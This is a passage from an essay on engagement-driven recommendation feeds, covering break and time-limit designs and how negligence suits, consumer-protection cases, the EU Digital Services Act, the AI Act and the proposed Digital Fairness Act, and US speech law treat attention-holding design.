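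That finding is consistent with people wanting different things at noon and at midnight. A description written at noon is closer to a considered preference than a reaction to a clip at midnight, which is still engagement, though more deliberate than watching. Workshop participants questioned whether written descriptions would work at scale, because if most people won't press a button, they may not write a sentence either.

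### Breaks, limits and corrections for temptation

A few other alternatives concern whether people should still be watching. These come closer to the woman's complaint than the earlier ones, which concern what people see.

Time limits that people set in advance are the simplest kind of stated wish. In a 2020 screen-time experiment, these limits reduced use by 16 per cent over twelve weeks, although people often overrode them.

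Owners might lose less if their systems suggest breaks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a user whose interest falls as she consumes content and recovers when she rests. Its equations come from ecological models in which predators that eat too many prey end up starving. In the model, an engagement-maximising system that never lets her rest exhausts her interest, so she comes back less often. Well-timed breaks can increase her long-run engagement.

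Whether the owner benefits from suggesting breaks depends on what the owner counts. With one set of numbers that fits the equations, a user who never gets a break asks for something to watch 15 times a day. If the system answers half of her requests by suggesting a break, her interest recovers and she asks 20 times a day, but she receives only ten items. Visits rise by a third, but an owner who earns from advertisements beside each item loses a third of that income. For users whose interest stays high without breaks, suggesting them would reduce the number of visits too.

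Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from two real datasets, and it did considerably better than systems based only on immediate engagement. But it schedules breaks to maximise engagement, not to follow users' wishes, so it would suggest a break to a user who wants to be in bed by ten only if that brought her back more often.

Anwar and colleagues propose a ranking meant to benefit the user instead. It depends on how enriching and how tempting each item is, which nobody can observe directly. They estimate both by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do.

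As a simplified example, suppose that enrichment gets a quarter of the weight when the user chooses a clip and three-quarters when she rates it, with temptation making up the rest. If her choices imply a score of 7 for a clip of cats and her rating implies a score of 3, the clip's enrichment must be 1 and its temptation 9. The system would then recommend the clip only when the alternative was likely to be even worse for her.

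The answer depends on the weights. If ratings depended equally on enrichment and temptation, the same two scores would imply an enrichment of −5, so the clip would be harmful, not just trivial. The method also suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose from several items, better than feeds where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it. It is therefore less suited to an app that starts each clip automatically.

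Nobody seems to have tried this ranking on a real platform. Its effect on use would depend on what each person would otherwise be doing. For example, it would keep a user on the platform if she would otherwise gamble, but not if she would otherwise sleep. The platform's owner would have no difficulty keeping the user who would gamble, but letting a user leave to sleep means deliberately giving up time she would have spent there. Anwar and colleagues note that Netflix's Reed Hastings has described the company as competing with everything people do to unwind, including sleep.

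### Wishes about content and wishes about time

The evidence suggests that how much owners lose by following users' wishes depends on which wishes they follow. Demoting clickbait has benefited YouTube in the long run, and apparently Facebook too. On Twitter, demoting hostile political posts didn't reduce how much people liked and shared, according to an experiment that Milli and colleagues cite. When users say they want better posts, an owner may well be able to provide them and keep most of the users' time. In such cases, the conflict between users' wishes and owners' interests comes largely from mismeasurement, and waiting for long-term results would resolve much of it.

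A wish to spend less time is different, because the owner loses minutes of use by granting it. The owner can recover the loss only if people who feel better about the app remain users for longer. Suppose a user cuts her time by 16 per cent, as people with limits did. If every minute earned the owner the same amount, she would have to remain a user for 19 per cent longer to make up for it, or nearly six years instead of five. If the last minutes of a visit earn less than the first, as Instagram's Tessa Lyons testified, a smaller increase would be enough.

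Effective limits could benefit a platform's owner by keeping users who would otherwise leave. Instagram found that teenagers who said the app interfered with their lives were more likely to delete it. But the owner gains nothing this way from users who would have stayed anyway. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the matter, which would give a random group of users effective limits by default and track how much time they spend on the platform and whether they stay over several years.

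A company may resist its users' wishes even when it would profit from letting them leave, because its staff might not benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie employees' performance reviews and incentives closely to engagement. A product manager whose bonus depends on this half-year's engagement figures has little reason to launch a change that lowers them now and raises profits in two years.

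## How courts and regulators treat designs that hold attention

If a company's staff have little reason to let users leave, a court or regulator can give them one without first deciding what counts as manipulation. It applies a rule, and somebody has to prove whatever the rule requires, such as an injury, a false statement or a missing safeguard. In the case of the woman's ninety minutes, the company might have broken one rule and not another.

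### Negligence in Los Angeles

A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM brought the Los Angeles case in which Mark Zuckerberg and Cristos Goodrow testified about their companies' time-spent goals. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay were there to keep users engaged, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

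In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their platforms. It awarded KGM $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent.

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this was a substantial cause of her injury. She doesn't have to show that the company hid anything or wanted to hurt her. For punitive damages, California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Its definition of malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. That is close to recklessness, so the jury found more than carelessness.

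The verdict is weaker evidence against ranking than against the rest of the design. Autoplay and infinite scroll can work with any ranking, so a juror could find for KGM without thinking that the ranking had harmed her.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and can't be linked to a single app. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but the case was the first of more than 20 "bellwether" trials, which help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth.

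The woman in bed would have a weak case. Courts don't usually award damages for a bad night's sleep, and a jury could reduce any award because she was partly at fault. If months of lost sleep had made her ill, her age wouldn't rule out a claim, but she would have to prove that the app had caused the illness, rather than, say, the worries that were already keeping her awake.

### What Meta told the public

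A New Mexico jury found against Meta on 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, according to the dates in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The attorney general had sued in 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, mainly accusing Meta of misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual exploitation.

A larger case opened in a federal court in Oakland in August. A coalition of 29 states alleged that Meta had intentionally designed addictive systems despite knowing the risks, and some projections put the possible damages above $1 trillion (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). The states also accused Meta of hiding the addictive features from the public and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

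State attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta covering 47 states on 26 August, the day after Adam Mosseri began testifying and before a jury had decided whether the states' allegations were true. PBS News reported that the settlement was worth $17 billion. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, taken from court records. Either sum is about one month of Meta's revenue. Meta agreed to set daily time limits, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours, check users' ages more reliably and limit the display of "like" counts. These measures are for children, so adults' feeds could stay as they are.

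State consumer-protection cases like these depend heavily on showing that a company deceived people about its app's safety. The hidden-influence view concerns a different deception, about how the app influences its users. A company can lie about safety even if its app works openly, or disclose the risks while running a feed whose workings no outsider can follow. If an attorney general proves that Meta misled parents, that doesn't prove its feed manipulated their children, and a company could answer the deception complaint by adding a warning and changing nothing else.

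### The Digital Services Act

European Union law comes closer to the philosophers' question because it uses the word "manipulate". Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids them to design or run an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of intent or injury and protects adults as well as children.

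The wording of Article 25 might well cover an app that starts the next clip before a tired adult has thought about stopping. But the article has a broad exception for practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Consumer law covers unfair practices that affect a "transactional decision", and lawyers have come to read this as including a decision to go on using a service. As that reading becomes more firmly established, Article 25 applies to fewer practices. A lawyer for such a user might therefore have to start with the older consumer rules, which legislators wrote before feeds of this kind existed.

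The Act has separate rules for recommender systems. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what it recommends, and any options users have to change them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These rules resemble the disclosure and exit tests and have the same weakness. The woman could learn that the app's recommendations depend on how long she watches, but she probably knew that already. She could also switch to an unprofiled feed, which few people do.

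Articles 34 and 35 go further for the largest platforms, which must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to people's mental and physical well-being, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

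The Commission's February findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender system are the closest to the woman's complaint. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thought constantly "rewarding" users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". This is much the same idea as moreishness, and it doesn't depend on what the clips are about. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

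The July findings were about the protection of minors, and the November findings were about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to a Commission press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), when someone repeatedly watches such videos, TikTok's system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Brown made the same complaint about the man who stopped at a video for twelve seconds. The Commission treats this mistake as a possible breach of the law, at least where repeating it could make people ill.

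Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system, and one described the investigation as "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok had listed some of the problems in its own risk assessments. That helps the Commission under these articles, because it argues that the company failed to analyse the risks properly or put suitable safeguards in place. TikTok disputes the November findings too and can still contest the evidence. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

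These duties depend on harm and on the care a company takes to prevent it. A regulator doesn't have to prove that TikTok meant to keep people watching against their judgement. It also doesn't have to prove what happened on a particular evening, which makes the duties easier to enforce than negligence but less useful to an individual. A platform could comply by studying compulsive use and taking sensible steps to reduce it, and a user might still stay up watching until midnight.

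### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act contains an outright ban, in force since February 2025. Since the Act defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate recommendations, the ban could in principle apply to a feed. Under Article 5(1)(a), all of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
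3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The woman's session might satisfy the third condition, if the selection of clips kept her up. It less clearly satisfies the second, because she knew what time it was and what the app was for. The first condition raises the dispute about intent again. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody chose the technique in order to manipulate, yet the second condition can be met by an effect nobody aimed for, and the Act's preamble says that the company needn't have intended significant harm. It is therefore unclear whether the first condition covers a feed that learned by trial and error to exploit tiredness, since nobody may have chosen that technique.

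One night's lost sleep would almost certainly not meet the fourth condition. Harm can accumulate, so a pattern of such nights across many users might meet it. But a regulator would have to show that the feed had caused the harm, and the average effects on mood that researchers have measured are small.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only where they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. It could protect a child, or perhaps someone in severe debt whom an app steers towards gambling. Late-night tiredness is not a listed vulnerability. The Act therefore uses the language of manipulation more directly than most laws, but its ban probably doesn't cover ordinary overuse.

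### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission described the directive as coming from a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy" (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. Its rules would apply only a year after it entered into force.

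Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every trader with an online interface. It would close the gap left by the exception in the Digital Services Act, and a design would only have to be "likely" to deceive or manipulate to breach it. The proposal also lists ten practices that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

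*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposed Act explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Watching "one more clip" could then be a commercial decision that a company must not distort, even if the user never pays for anything. The proposal also recognises that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, but only a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" would count. Ordinary tiredness probably isn't grave enough, although the recommender system may have learned to use it to keep people watching.

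*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Article 17 would let adults switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. These include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. Because the rule depends on the design and its foreseeable effect, a company couldn't defend itself by saying that it only wanted people to enjoy the app. But users would have to find the setting themselves.

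The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that this repeats the mistake of cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves by clicking. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted people to have to opt in. Those respondents aren't a representative sample, but Meta's experience with hiding "like" counts, where the default mattered far more than the option, supports her view. She also worries that companies will use the option to turn the features off as a defence against a charge of manipulation under Article 10, and wants the text to rule this out.

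The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, makes the opposite criticism. It objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission has cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover anything engaging, "from books to television". The first objection is about the disputed word "addiction", but a rule about compulsive use doesn't need a diagnosis. The last objection is stronger, because "excessive" needs a standard, and regulators who supply their own may end up judging people's tastes. Letting users turn the features off partly avoids this problem, because each user decides how much is too much. A rule that the features must be off for everyone would need a firmer standard for what counts as excessive.

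Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a law that lists prohibited features will always be somewhat behind, because a company that can no longer use autoplay still has a reason to find another way to hold attention, most obviously through the ranking itself. For minors, the European Parliament has already gone further and asked for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms, according to *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

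The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it turns on | Would it cover an adult's ninety minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in Los Angeles | Careless design that causes injury | Not without a real injury |
| State consumer-protection law, as in New Mexico | Mainly deception of the public | Only if the company misled her |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive, manipulative or distorting design | Possibly, but consumer law may displace it |
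| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Risk of serious harm, and failure to reduce it | As part of a wider pattern, not as a single evening |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, distorted decision and significant harm | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with significant harm | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Design likely to deceive, manipulate or distort | Possibly |
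| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Design that foreseeably encourages compulsive use | Yes, but only by giving her an off switch |

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), Cass Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and that either autonomy or welfare can justify this right. The argument from autonomy is that manipulation fails to respect people as agents, and the argument from welfare is that it replaces a person's own choice with that of an outsider, who usually knows less about her life.

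He is more cautious about turning this into a legal right. A general ban might be too vague for people to know what it forbids, and so broad that it covers much of ordinary life. Lying in itself isn't illegal either. He therefore suggests that legislators start by prohibiting particular practices, on the principle that some manipulation is a form of theft. The clearest cases are when a company gets people to take on costs they never really agreed to, such as a free trial that quietly becomes a subscription.

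It is harder to say whether the app stole the woman's evening. In his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein counts time, along with money, among the things people can lose to such tricks. But a subscriber who never noticed the renewal didn't agree to it, whereas the woman watched every clip. The comparison works better if she had set a limit and the app bypassed it, because she had then refused in advance. The welfare argument gives her only limited support, because a law that sent her to bed would also replace her choice with an outsider's, as the app does if it holds her against her judgement.

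### Ranking as protected speech

In the United States, the main objection to restricting these designs is that platforms are doing what editors do when they choose what to show people. A newspaper that puts a lurid story on its front page to sell copies is exercising freedom of the press, and a court couldn't punish it for holding readers' attention. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

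A second American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, makes it harder to hold platforms liable for their designs. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Platforms argue that liability for design amounts to liability for content. On this argument, an endless feed of dull posts would not hold anyone's attention, so if a feed does harm, the posts must cause much of it.

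Plaintiffs reply that they object to features that work the same way whatever the posts contain. Courts have divided over this argument in cases about much the same products. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the California state cases, including KGM's, allowed negligence claims to go ahead, reasoning that the design could have caused harm regardless of the content. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases, held that Section 230 barred claims over several features, including endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but she allowed claims over failure to warn people to continue.

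A feed of parking regulations would hold few people's attention however it was designed, so content is necessary for the harm. That doesn't make content the cause a court should care about. A loudspeaker may need music to damage someone's hearing, but a limit on its volume still isn't a rule about music. This argument works well for autoplay and notifications at night. It is weaker for ranking, because a ranking is a selection of content, and ordering a company to select differently looks much more like interfering with editing.

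A feed tuned for time spent may have less First Amendment protection than a newspaper. The majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to any independent standards of content. An owner who says he merely gives people what they want is describing something close to such a feed. If he claims instead that the ranking expresses his own editorial judgement, he may find it harder to deny responsibility for the result. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that recommendations were TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in a case against Meta the next year.

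Platforms combine engagement with penalties for things like clickbait, so most feeds fall somewhere between the newspaper and the case that the Supreme Court set aside. The objection is strongest against a law that tells an owner which clips to favour, and weakest against one that makes him honour a limit a user has set. For example, a law requiring an app to stop at ten o'clock when a user has asked it to would apply whatever the clips were about, and the owner could still rank them as he liked until then.
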